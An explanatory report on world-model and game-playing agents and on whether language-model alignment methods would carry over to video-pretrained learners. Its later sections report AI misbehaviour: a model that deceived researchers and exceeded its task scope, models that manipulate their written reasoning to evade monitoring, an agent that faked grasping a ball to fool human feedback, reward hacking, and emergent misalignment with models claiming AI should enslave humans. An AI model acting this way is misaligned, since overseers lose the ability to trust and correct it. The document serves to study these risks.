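Another agent, Dreamer 3, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without any human data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes how it starts from random values, builds a world model from its own experience, and uses that model to improve its policy. Every Dreamer 3 agent trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play.

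Dreamer 3's version of the task was easier, so this result doesn't mean it is a hundred times better at exploring. It received a list of the items it was carrying, and it could craft an item with a single abstract action, whereas VPT's agent had to move a mouse around a menu. The result still refutes the idea that an agent must copy people before it can explore a world as complicated as Minecraft. For Dreamer 3, learning to predict the consequences of its own actions was enough, at least with simplified controls.

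Even 1,400 hours of trial and error would be impractical for most robots, which can break things and need someone to put objects back in place after each attempt. This is the main reason to let an agent practise inside a world model instead.

### Practising inside a learned world model

Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer 4 never touches the real game during training. It learns from 2,541 hours of Minecraft that OpenAI's paid players recorded for VPT, in three stages:

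1. A world model learns to predict the next frames from earlier frames and actions.
2. The researchers add two outputs to the same network. One is a policy that copies the players' actions for a given task, and the other predicts whether the task has just been completed, which serves as the reward. There are 20 tasks.
3. Starting from a recorded situation, the policy chooses actions, the world model generates what happens next, and the reward output scores it. Training makes an action more likely if things went better than expected afterwards, and less likely if they went worse.

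"Better than expected" refers to the discounted sum of rewards, with a discount factor γ of 0.997 per step. A reward 231 steps away, or less than 12 seconds, counts half as much as an immediate one. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to get a diamond, so at the start of the game the diamond would count for practically nothing. The researchers got around this by giving the agent a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks during the test. People chose these tasks, and the agent learned how to carry them out.

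In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time. It found diamonds in 0.7% of episodes and was the first agent to do so without practising in the game. A policy built on Gemma 3, Google's open vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes after fine-tuning on the same recordings. VPT's cloned policy, before any training with rewards, rarely got further than making sticks.

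An agent trained to copy the players did better using the world model's features than using Gemma 3's, although Gemma 3 had far more pretraining, so learning to predict the game's video taught the network something useful for playing it. Practice inside the world model then raised the agent's success rates further and made it faster, and it helped most with the hardest items.

The paper also reports that the world model can learn mostly from video without actions, but the agent that found diamonds did not learn this way. It had the recorded actions for all 2,541 hours. The result on unlabelled video comes from a separate experiment that measured only the accuracy of predictions. Hafner and colleagues gave the model all of the video but only some of the actions, then scored it on a scale from 0% (a model trained without actions) to 100% (a model trained with all of them). PSNR compares two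 images pixel by pixel, while SSIM compares their structure:

| Actions available in training | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Only those from Minecraft's ordinary world, tested in its two other worlds | 76% | 80% |

The last row is the most encouraging for video pretraining. Minecraft's two other worlds, the Nether and the End, look very different from the ordinary one, and the model was trained only on video of them, without recorded actions. It could still predict fairly well what a key press would do there. When the training data contained no video of the Nether, its predictions there were poor. Internet video could therefore let an agent practice in places where nobody has recorded actions, though Hafner and colleagues leave pretraining on such video to future work.

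A policy that practises in a world model learns whatever works in the model, including its mistakes. To find such mistakes, the researchers had a person play inside several Minecraft world models. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4's model and five in Oasis, the best of the others. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in whole structures that nobody had built, so an agent practising there could learn that three blocks are enough for a wall. Dreamer 4's model also has flaws. Its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes turn into other items. To limit the effect of such errors, the researchers penalise the policy for moving too far from the players' behaviour. They also train the model's predictions on ordinary stretches of play, because training only on successful ones would make the model too optimistic.

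Practice of this kind can make an agent much better at using rules the world model has already learned, but it cannot teach the agent a rule that was missing from the footage, because the model would have to invent the result. To learn how a device works when it is unlike anything in the training data, the agent has to try the real device.

### Tasks and scores from another model

Practice in a real environment also requires a way to choose tasks and judge attempts. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, uses Gemini, Google's general model, for both. The agent itself is a small version of Gemini, so much of its knowledge comes from text and images. The team fine-tuned it mostly on recordings of people playing 3D games.

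The team tested the method in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. One copy of Gemini proposes a task that seems achievable in the current situation. The agent attempts it, and another copy scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 counts as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

On a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire, the original agent succeeded at less than a quarter. After several rounds it passed the threshold on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game. But Gemini supplied both the rewards and the scores, so some of the improvement may reflect learning what Gemini scores highly rather than how to do the tasks. In a second test, after the agent had practised tasks chosen by Gemini, a person instructed it step by step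 through the game's progression. It got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour. This result is more convincing because the agent could not have built the shelter by only appearing competent.

The team also ran the cycle inside Genie 3, a world model that generates photorealistic environments on request. The agent practised in generated cities, where its scores often rose by 25 points or more. It then did better on most tasks in generated natural landscapes, where it had not practised. The tasks mainly involved navigating to a target, but the results show that an agent can improve when other models supply the environment, the tasks and the rewards.

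Self-improvement depended on starting with a reasonably capable agent, because an agent that fails nearly every time produces few successes to learn from. Without fine-tuning on gameplay, the small Gemini succeeded at 3.2% of tasks in the training games and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, despite considerable work on the instructions.

Minecraft was also missing from the fine-tuned agent's gameplay data, but before any practice in the new games, the agent completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories. On a sample of tasks, first-time players succeeded at about 19% in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. *SIMA 2* suggests that the agent is approaching this level but warns against direct comparison, because people tended to fail by running out of time and the agent by exploring badly.

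### Learning a game without changing the weights

An agent can also learn a new environment entirely within its context. DeepMind worked on this using rewards and no human video. In 2021 it trained agents on millions of generated tasks in a simulated 3D world called XLand, and they could handle many new tasks there, often by experimenting until something worked. Their 2023 successor, the Adaptive Agent, had several attempts at each task and could remember the earlier ones. With its weights frozen, it improved on unfamiliar XLand tasks about as quickly as people did. Its training had rewarded it for learning quickly, and this ability carried over to new tasks of the same general kind.

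ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, is now the best-known test of learning new skills after pretraining. A score of 100% now means finishing every level in no more actions than the median person who completed it. The ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public to set this standard, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The original standard was the second-best player, which rewarded luck too much, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

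The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The alternative, called a provider adapter, also keeps the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Scores for the newest models come from ARC Prize's leaderboard and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on the results the Foundation released on 4 December:

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
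|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The Foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

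The models have the same weights under both harnesses, so the gap between the two columns must come from what they can remember of their own exploration. OpenAI reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model's score tripled once it could keep its earlier reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra's notes on a game are in a compact private shorthand that records where things are, what each control does, and which moves have to come next. In a different set-up that let it run code, it built a maze solver for a game with guards, added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned this way of playing into a fixed procedure. A language model writes the game's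 rules as a program, tests the program against everything it has observed, and uses it to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with this procedure, compared with 13% without it.

Such a program is a world model, like Dreamer 4's, but the agent writes it during a single game instead of learning it from thousands of hours of recordings. This is possible because the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game are short and never vary. Nobody could write a comparable program for folding in egg whites, so learning from video still has a role there.

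The leading systems are all general language models. Their training data may well include some video, but they did not learn to act by the methods FDM-1 or DreamZero use. Much smaller language models also do well. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reports that a compressed open model running on one graphics card scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The system learns each game by testing guesses in short bursts of actions, and it keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. No part of it was trained specifically as an exploration policy.

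These agents satisfy most of the definition of a general learner without the video pretraining Standard Intelligence proposes. The main qualification is that the games are narrow. ARC Prize describes them as deterministic and closed-ended, and doesn't consider the result proof of general intelligence. The games also confirm success by ending a level when the player wins. An agent that has to guess its goal in an office or a kitchen may get no such confirmation, and could become very efficient at pursuing the wrong goal.

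### Whether rewards should come first

Most developers start with prediction or copying and add rewards later. In *Position*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that this order is a mistake and that general intelligence requires pretraining with rewards. Their paper is about language models, but the argument applies at least as well to video. Recorded data mostly shows the results of thinking and leaves out the thinking, so a model trained to predict it can rely on surface regularities. For instance, it might learn from sums such as "5 + 3 = 8" that an equals sign follows the second number, without learning to add. Training with rewards then starts from these habits, and the model may never lose them.

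Their main analogy is Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first copied human games and then improved through rewards, while its successor AlphaZero learned from rewards alone and became stronger. Since the two systems differed in many other ways, Han and colleagues ran a controlled version on a 9-by-9 board. One agent learned only from rewards. The others first copied games by the top 100 players, and then either stopped there or trained with rewards under a penalty for departing from what they had copied. In simplified form, these agents maximised

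expected reward − β · D(π, π₀),

where π is the current policy, π₀ the copied one, D a measure of the difference between them, and β the strength of the penalty.

| Opponent | Games won by the rewards-only agent |
|---|---|
| Copying only | 100% |
| Copying, then rewards, β = 0.1 | 66% |
| Copying, then rewards, β = 0.5 | 92% |

The agent did worse the more strongly it was tied to human play. Han and colleagues expect the difference to disappear without the penalty and with unlimited training, so the penalty holds the agent back at least as much as the copying does.

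A second experiment used a small language model and questions about which vectors are at right angles. Training with rewards raised its score on new questions from 89% to 93%. When the researchers trained it on questions with bare answers before training it with rewards, it got every training question right but scored 80% on new ones. It had learned to answer immediately, so it never produced the intermediate steps that rewards could have reinforced. Both versions started from a model pretrained on ordinary text, so the result is a good argument against copying bare answers but a much weaker one against pretraining on recorded data in general.

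Han and colleagues claimed that general intelligence requires training with rewards first, citing the failures of models such as GPT-4o and o1 at simple tasks in obscure programming languages. That claim now looks doubtful, because language-model developers have kept pretraining models before training them with rewards, and their models can now work out unfamiliar games from scratch. Training with rewards first might still work better, but the usual order has limited models less than the paper predicted.

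The best reply to Han and colleagues is that copying people makes exploration practical. If a task needs *n* correct steps in a row and the agent picks the right one with probability *p* each time, it needs about 1/pⁿ attempts for one success. Chopping the tree in the VPT example takes 60 actions, so raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 by copying people would cut the number of attempts from more than a billion billion to about 560. Han and colleagues agree that training from scratch with rewards is infeasible for language, where a model chooses among about 40,000 tokens at every step. They propose starting with artificial tasks that offer far fewer choices and moving on to language later, but they leave open which tasks to use and how the skills would transfer. The XLand agents are an example of the first half of this plan, since they learned to adapt from rewards alone, but only within XLand.

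The same formula shows that copying people can do harm when they rarely take the necessary step, because it can push *p* below what random choice would give and greatly increase the number of attempts needed. Something like this kept one of VPT's agents from learning to smelt iron. Broad imitation therefore helps most with new tasks made up of actions people often take.

Dupoux and colleagues want to combine learning by observation and learning by action instead of choosing an order. Learning by observation handles huge amounts of data well, but it provides no way to choose what to look at next and makes it hard to tell causes from coincidences. Learning by action can do both, but it is slow and needs well-specified rewards. Observation can help by supplying compact descriptions of the world, predictions to plan with, and internal rewards such as curiosity. They propose a third component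 that switches between the two, as a toddler with a new toy may first watch another child and then start pulling at it. The proposed system is untested. They also complain that deployed models don't learn, which is still true of the models' weights, but the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much a model can learn in its context.

It is still hard to decide how tightly to tie an agent to its pretrained behaviour. VPT's agent needed the penalty for departing from that behaviour to avoid forgetting useful skills, but the penalty made the Go agents play worse. Han and colleagues add that language models trained without one tend to produce gibberish that happens to score well. A weaker penalty lets an agent discover more, including ways of earning the reward that its developers did not want.

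## What alignment methods rely on in language models

Most of what developers know about keeping a model from pursuing the wrong things comes from language models. Standard Intelligence considers the alignment methods used on those models insufficient for a general learner. Whether the methods would work even as well on a model pretrained on video depends on what makes them work on text.

### How developers align a language model

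After pretraining, a language model can continue almost any text, including threats and instructions for making poison. Developers usually begin to narrow what it writes by training it on requests followed by good replies. The model learns to predict the reply, which is behaviour cloning with words as the actions.

Preference training comes next. People or other models compare two answers, A and B, and pick the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score *r* such that

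P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores two points higher than another wins 88% of the time. The language model learns to produce answers that score well.

Developers also write down principles in a document, which OpenAI calls a "spec" and Anthropic calls a "constitution". Another model judges whether a response fits the document and sets the reward accordingly. In a fourth method, developers add stories and articles to the training text about AI systems that behave well and explain why. The model learns from these as it does from any other text.

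These methods use far less data than pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used an open recipe with 2.15 million example conversations, about 150,000 of them on safety, and 270,000 comparisons. Training on the conversations took about 4 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for pretraining. No set of examples can cover every request, so the model has to handle the rest using something it has already learned.

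### A character learned from text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model's behavior draws on characters it learned in pretraining. To predict the next line of a story, the model has to represent what the people in the story want and believe. By training on internet text, it learns to simulate many characters, including fictional AIs. Post-training, the alignment stage that follows, selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. The model then learns from each training example what kind of character would respond that way, as well as the response.

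Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to a careful assistant, who leaves a security hole in 1 program out of 100, and 1% to a malicious one, who does so in 80 out of 100. By Bayes' rule, one insecure program raises the probability of the malicious character from 1% to 45%, and a second raises it to 98%, though real training proceeds in much smaller steps. If the user had asked for insecure code, say for a security course, both characters would supply it equally often, so the probabilities would not change.

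The account makes sense of some otherwise odd results. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When prompted to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Other researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controls how malicious the model becomes after bad fine-tuning. The pattern also appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters.

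Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin toss decides between a simple probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water, and had it continue the message. It wrote the outcome that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other outcome 1%. Over many such messages, the version without post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal odds. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

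The account also has limits that matter for video. An agent that starts from random values and learns Go through rewards alone has no characters to draw on, and Marks and colleagues accept that its goals may be nothing like a person's. They think the account could also be weaker for models that work with inputs no human has, such as genomic data or industrial sensor readings. A recording of someone using a spreadsheet is much closer to what humans see, but all of Marks and colleagues' evidence comes from language models.

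### What the pretraining text changes

If a model takes its characters from text, training it on different text should change its behaviour. Tice and colleagues tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their data. They described situations to each model and had it choose between two actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it would suit an AI with bad goals, for example by making the AI's successor loyal to it.

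| Change to the pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The added documents described situations like those in the first column of results, but they were not written for the questions in the second column. The fall from 40% to 6% in the second column is therefore the better evidence of a general effect.

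The difference persisted after alignment training. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with added text about well-behaved AI. Adding this text only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

After post-training, the model pretrained on more text about misbehaving AI behaved better than the model pretrained on ordinary text. A developer who had measured only the pretrained models would have predicted the opposite. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. The models were small, though, and were tested on two-option questions, which differ greatly from the tasks an agent carries out.

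The Kempner Institute's *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* finds a similar pattern in how models weigh being informative against being kind. The choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects than the choice of feedback data or alignment method. A company that assembles millions of hours of video for pretraining is therefore probably already making alignment decisions, even if it doesn't see them that way.

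### What a video learner has to work with

The methods above need several things from a model, and video learners have some of them:

| Support | Language model | FDM-1 | World-action model such as DreamZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human behaviour to imitate | Written | Actions inferred from screen recordings | Visible movements, plus recorded robot commands |
| Norms and reasons in words | Vast amounts | Whatever people say in the transcripts | Mostly short descriptions and instructions |
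| Takes requests in words | Yes | Planned for later training | Yes, for physical tasks |
| Written reasoning to inspect | Usually | No | No, though some produce predicted video |
| Behaviour that people can compare | Yes | Yes | Yes |

FDM-1's training data includes 1.25 trillion transcript tokens, more than twice the total number used to pretrain Tice and colleagues' models, but it is unclear how closely the words are tied to the actions. Standard Intelligence notes that most actions have no transcript before them. People who do talk while they work probably describe what they are doing, as in "now I select this edge", far more often than they explain what they would refuse to do. FDM-1 could learn a good deal about honesty from speech without connecting it to its choice of actions.

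DreamZero connects words with actions, since an instruction changes the future it predicts. But its training pairs words with tasks such as folding a shirt, which does little to prepare it for an instruction like "fold the laundry, but leave anything that belongs to the neighbours". Agents built on a language model, such as SIMA 2 and Lumine, begin with all the supports listed for text in the table's first column. It is an open question how much these supports still govern their actions after training on gameplay.

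In writing, people state rules, argue about exceptions and complain about those who ignore them. Video often shows people keeping and breaking norms, but it seldom indicates which they are doing. For example, it may show one driver stopping at a red light on an empty road and another driving through, or people confirming on screen that they have read terms they never opened. Restraint is even harder to learn from video. If an office worker could open the folder with everyone's salaries but chooses not to, the recording contains no trace of that decision.

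Missing text can also be an advantage. Removing most of the material about AI from the training data lowered misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, so a model that has never read about AI that harms people may start out slightly less misaligned. However, it would also miss the much larger gain from reading about AI that behaves well.

### Why the methods might not carry over

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks people draw the wrong lesson from how pleasant language models are. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he attributes this pleasantness to a peculiarity of pretraining that he calls "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". When a language model learns that the next word in a text is "sorry", it also learns to output "sorry" in that situation. By contrast, a person who watches someone skateboard learns what skateboarding looks like, but won't do it unless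 they want to.

His example is a man called Ahmed, who is queueing for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that people who stand there get ice cream after a few minutes. Learning this fact about the world doesn't make the observer respect queues, and the observer could also use it to push in if that worked better.

Byrnes attributes about 99% of language models' competent behaviour to imitation. He illustrates this with partly invented odds of a model producing a difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after everything else. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten in that improvement. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that an AI can do impressive things either by imitating people or by searching for actions that bring about a desired result. Imitating people brings human decency with it, but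 a search for results leaves decency out unless someone builds it into the goal, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to do that.

By Byrnes's argument, how dangerous a video learner is depends on how much of its behaviour comes from copying people and how much from rewards, so not all video learners fall on the dangerous side. FDM-1 copies people's inferred actions, much as a language model learns its behaviour from observation, and should pick up some ordinary human restraint at the keyboard. Dreamer 4's world model learns from footage what follows from each action, but not which outcomes to prefer. Its policy then gets its aims from rewards, with a penalty that keeps it close to what the players did.

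That is still a problem for a general learner, which has to go beyond what people showed it. Byrnes expects rewards to change language models in the same way. He argues that preference training removes rude and incoherent behaviour but can't separate sincere niceness from niceness that lasts only until an opportunity comes up, because both look the same to the judge. On his account, rewards for succeeding at hard tasks then favour the second kind. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes a related weakness in *An Alien Mind* (2026). After enough training on very hard objectives, a model whose thoughts seem aligned can learn to bend those thoughts as needed to reach the goal.

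A commenter on Byrnes's essay objects that a learner built on human imitation might keep human-like goals as training with rewards takes it further. Byrnes replies that if a system keeps learning for long enough, the process that selects its new ideas by their results will eventually outweigh the influence of pretraining. Neither side has a decisive experiment. Byrnes also holds that models relying on imitation can never work things out far beyond human data. Today's language models can explore and master unfamiliar games, so the disagreement now concerns existing systems as well as future ones. Their success doesn't refute Byrnes, however, because they have had a lot of training with rewards.

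*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a policy as planning towards a goal if it represents outcomes it could bring about, predicts which plans lead to them, and consistently picks plans that lead to a favoured set of outcomes. Video pretraining is meant to supply the representations and predictions. Rewards can then determine which outcomes the policy favours, and these may be the wrong ones. Ngo and colleagues add that imitation might produce goals without any rewards, since the people being imitated have goals of their own. A policy cloned from video might acquire goals in the same way.

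### Why they might carry over after all

The procedure itself carries over easily to video because its formula for preferences doesn't involve words. People can watch two clips of a robot loading a dishwasher and pick the better one, and a reward model can learn from their choices.

What the policy learns from human feedback is less certain. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that was trained with human feedback to grab a ball with a claw, but learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only seemed to be grasping the ball. Language models also learn to exploit flaws in reward models, but comparisons of video can also leave it unclear why people prefer one clip. If people always prefer the clip in which a robot stops for a toddler, the robot might learn to stop for toddlers, for anything small that moves, or for anything that enters the bottom of the picture. A language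 model trained on a similar comparison has already read a great deal about why people are careful around children, whereas a video learner may have only the clips to learn from.

The other argument for carry-over is that video of people also provides a human starting point. *DreamDojo*, for example, presents a robot world model pretrained on 44,000 hours of first-person footage of people in everyday situations. Such footage shows people holding scissors by the blades when they pass them to someone, and stepping around cats. A policy that copies them picks up these habits without anyone stating them. Video may even reflect actual behavior better than text does, since people often write about how one ought to behave.

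Habits learned from video help only in familiar situations. A robot that can lift 200 kilograms, or an agent that can send a thousand emails in a minute, will face choices that no person on film has faced. A written principle such as "ask before doing anything you can't undo" at least applies to those choices. A world model like DreamDojo's learns careful behaviour as a fact about how human hands move, so whether a robot that plans with the model is careful depends on the goal it is given.

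Some critics doubt that even models trained on text start out humanlike. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares a language model to an actress who learns to predict all the drunks in a bar, and argues that predicting many people takes different machinery from being one. Marks and colleagues answer that training tends to reuse existing structures, as evolution reused the same forelimb bones for arms, wings and flippers. If a model can already simulate a considerate person, they argue, adapting that ability is simpler than building a new kind of agent. This argument applies to a policy cloned from video to the extent that the policy has learned to represent people and their motives, not just their cursor movements.

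### How a narrow lesson spreads

Even on text, with all the supports in place, training can have unintended effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of harmless questions unrelated to code, asserting for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

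Betley and colleagues call this broad effect emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, as the persona account predicts. They also found it in a model with no alignment training, so it doesn't depend on how a particular company trains its assistant.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides more direct evidence about the cause. It identifies a small set of patterns in a model's internal activity that exist before the bad fine-tuning. Blocking these patterns throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without that fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

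*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) finds that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning helps to predict how aligned its answer will be afterwards. It is harder to predict which behaviours will change. Across 104 combinations of model and dataset, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that the usual misalignment score has a correlation of 0.84 with the overall size of the change in behaviour, but leaves unexplained 40.5% of the variation in which behaviours changed. Two models with the same score may therefore fail in different ways.

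Reading the training data is not a reliable safeguard either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining numbers could still make another model misaligned.

These experiments suggest two possibilities for a video learner, though none of them used one. If it has no shared representation of character, both good and bad lessons may stay narrow, and developers would have to teach caution separately for knives, stairs and bank transfers. If it does form something like characters, perhaps including a hurried worker who dismisses every security warning, then copying too many dismissed warnings could make it careless elsewhere. Fine-tuning a cloned policy on one kind of carelessness and testing it on others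 would help show which possibility is more accurate.

### The record in 2026

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays reports that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks in internal tests. Three weeks earlier, Pachocki had called GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so progress with one model evidently didn't guarantee progress with the next. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, and tests of that kind should carry over to video learners because they don't need text. But catching a failure by testing the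 finished model doesn't mean that developers could have predicted it.

Pachocki writes that in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. He attributes such failures to the limits of rewarding approved behaviour, a method whose success depends on how many situations the training covers and how well the model generalises from them.

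According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report also treats misalignment in high-stakes settings as one of three threat models for catastrophic risk, alongside automated research and the production of chemical and biological weapons.

The evidence from language models alone supports the view that current alignment methods don't steer models predictably. It doesn't show that a video learner would turn out worse, since nobody has put one through comparable training and tests.

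Developers of language models can also check alignment by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Pachocki writes that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, which arguably makes checking alignment methods even more important than the methods themselves. Reading a model's written reasoning has been OpenAI's main check, but he reports that it is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. FDM-1 writes no reasoning, so its developers would have to check it through its behaviour and internal activity from the start.

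## Fine-tuning agents on demonstrations and preferences

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a game-playing agent using the stages developers use to align a language model. The agent first copied a large amount of human play, then a small set of good examples, and finally learned from comparisons between its own attempts. This is probably the closest test of whether the procedure works on an agent that learned by copying what people do on a screen. The recordings included the players' controller inputs, so the agent needed no labeller, and its training involved no text.

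### One jumppad out of three

The game is *Bleeding Edge*, in which two teams of four fight across three islands. Each player starts at one of four points on a launch island and has to reach one of three jumppads, which throw the player onto the main island. The pads lead to different parts of the main island, so people use all three. Jelley and colleagues wanted an agent that always takes the pad they choose. A good player reaches a pad in about ten seconds, while an agent that acts at random never reaches one.

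The base policy, a network with 103 million parameters, learned to predict players' inputs from 9,875 hours of recorded matches. It receives the last 32 frames, about three seconds of play. In 1,000 attempts, it reached one of the jumppads 56% of the time and favoured the middle one, as people do. Some of the failures probably come from differences between training and test. For example, the recordings featured 13 characters while the test used only one, and the agent began each attempt with no earlier frames as input.

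The researchers then fine-tuned the policy on 300 good runs, 100 to each pad. It reached a pad in 89% of attempts and used the three pads more evenly than before. A policy of the same size that learned only from the 300 runs failed about twice as often. When that policy missed a pad and hit the wall behind, it kept running into the wall. The pretrained policy often turned round and came back to the pad, although none of the 300 runs showed this. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the idea that untidy human play teaches an agent to recover from its mistakes.

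### From comparisons to a reward

At this stage the agent could reach every pad, but its training had not favoured any one of them. To change that, the researchers recorded 2,400 of its runs and used a program instead of a human judge to compare them in pairs. The program ranked runs to the chosen pad highest, then runs to another pad, then runs that reached none. It broke ties in favour of the shorter run.

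The reward model gives each run τ a score r(τ). The formula that turns scores into probabilities is the one used for language models, known as Bradley–Terry. Training minimises the loss

L = −Σ log σ(r(τ_w) − r(τ_l)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

τ_w is the winner of each comparison and τ_l the loser. If the winner scores 2 points higher, the model has predicted the right outcome with a probability of 88%, and the comparison adds only 0.13 to the loss. If the winner scores 2 points lower, the model gave the right outcome 12%, and the comparison adds 2.13. Training therefore pushes hardest on the pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round.

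This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A high score means that a run was better than the others in the comparison, which may all have been bad. Jelley and colleagues rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1 before using them as rewards, a step they call crucial but often overlooked.

The reward model used the policy's internal features. After training on about 100 comparisons, which can be drawn from about 15 runs, it was over 90% accurate on new comparisons. A person could judge 100 comparisons in less than an hour.

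The researchers also trained reward models on random projections of the pixels, and these were much less consistent. For the right-hand pad, their accuracy fell with more comparisons and ended at about 20%, far below the 50% expected by chance. Of the agent's successful runs to that pad, 84% began at a single starting point at the bottom left of the island. Jelley and colleagues suspect that these reward models learned to prefer short runs from that point, whichever pad they led to. The comparisons were consistent with both that preference and the intended one, and the policy's features seem to have made the intended one easier to learn. This is somewhat reassuring for video learners, since the features came from copying play, without language.

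### Why the right pad was harder than the left

In the last stage, the agent made 9,600 attempts, which took about a day. The reward model scored each attempt once it was over, and a simple method called REINFORCE made the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The researchers adjusted only the last part of the network. They found they didn't need the usual penalty for moving away from the earlier policy, probably because most of the network stayed fixed.

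When the left pad was the target, the agent learned to go there consistently, even with a reward model trained on only 100 comparisons. When the right pad was the target, the agent reached it in only about 40% of attempts after a day of training. Jelley and colleagues had expected similar results for both pads, since the two tasks looked like mirror images.

The cause was that the fine-tuned agent rarely reached the right pad from the starting points on the right-hand side. Its runs to the left pad started fairly evenly from all four points, but only 1% of its runs to the right pad started from the right. If 300 of 1,000 attempts ended at the right pad, about three of those would have started on the right. About 500 attempts would have started there in total, so the success rate from that side would be 0.6%. The agent learned from batches of 16 attempts, so at first only about one batch in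 20 would have contained a success from that side. An agent that always succeeded from the left and never from the right would reach 50%, fairly close to the actual result.

To check this explanation, the researchers tested the base policy from before it was fine-tuned on the 300 runs. Its behaviour was more varied, and rewards steered it to the right pad almost as well as to the left, though slowly and with lower final success rates. Fine-tuning had made the agent more competent but harder to steer to the right pad.

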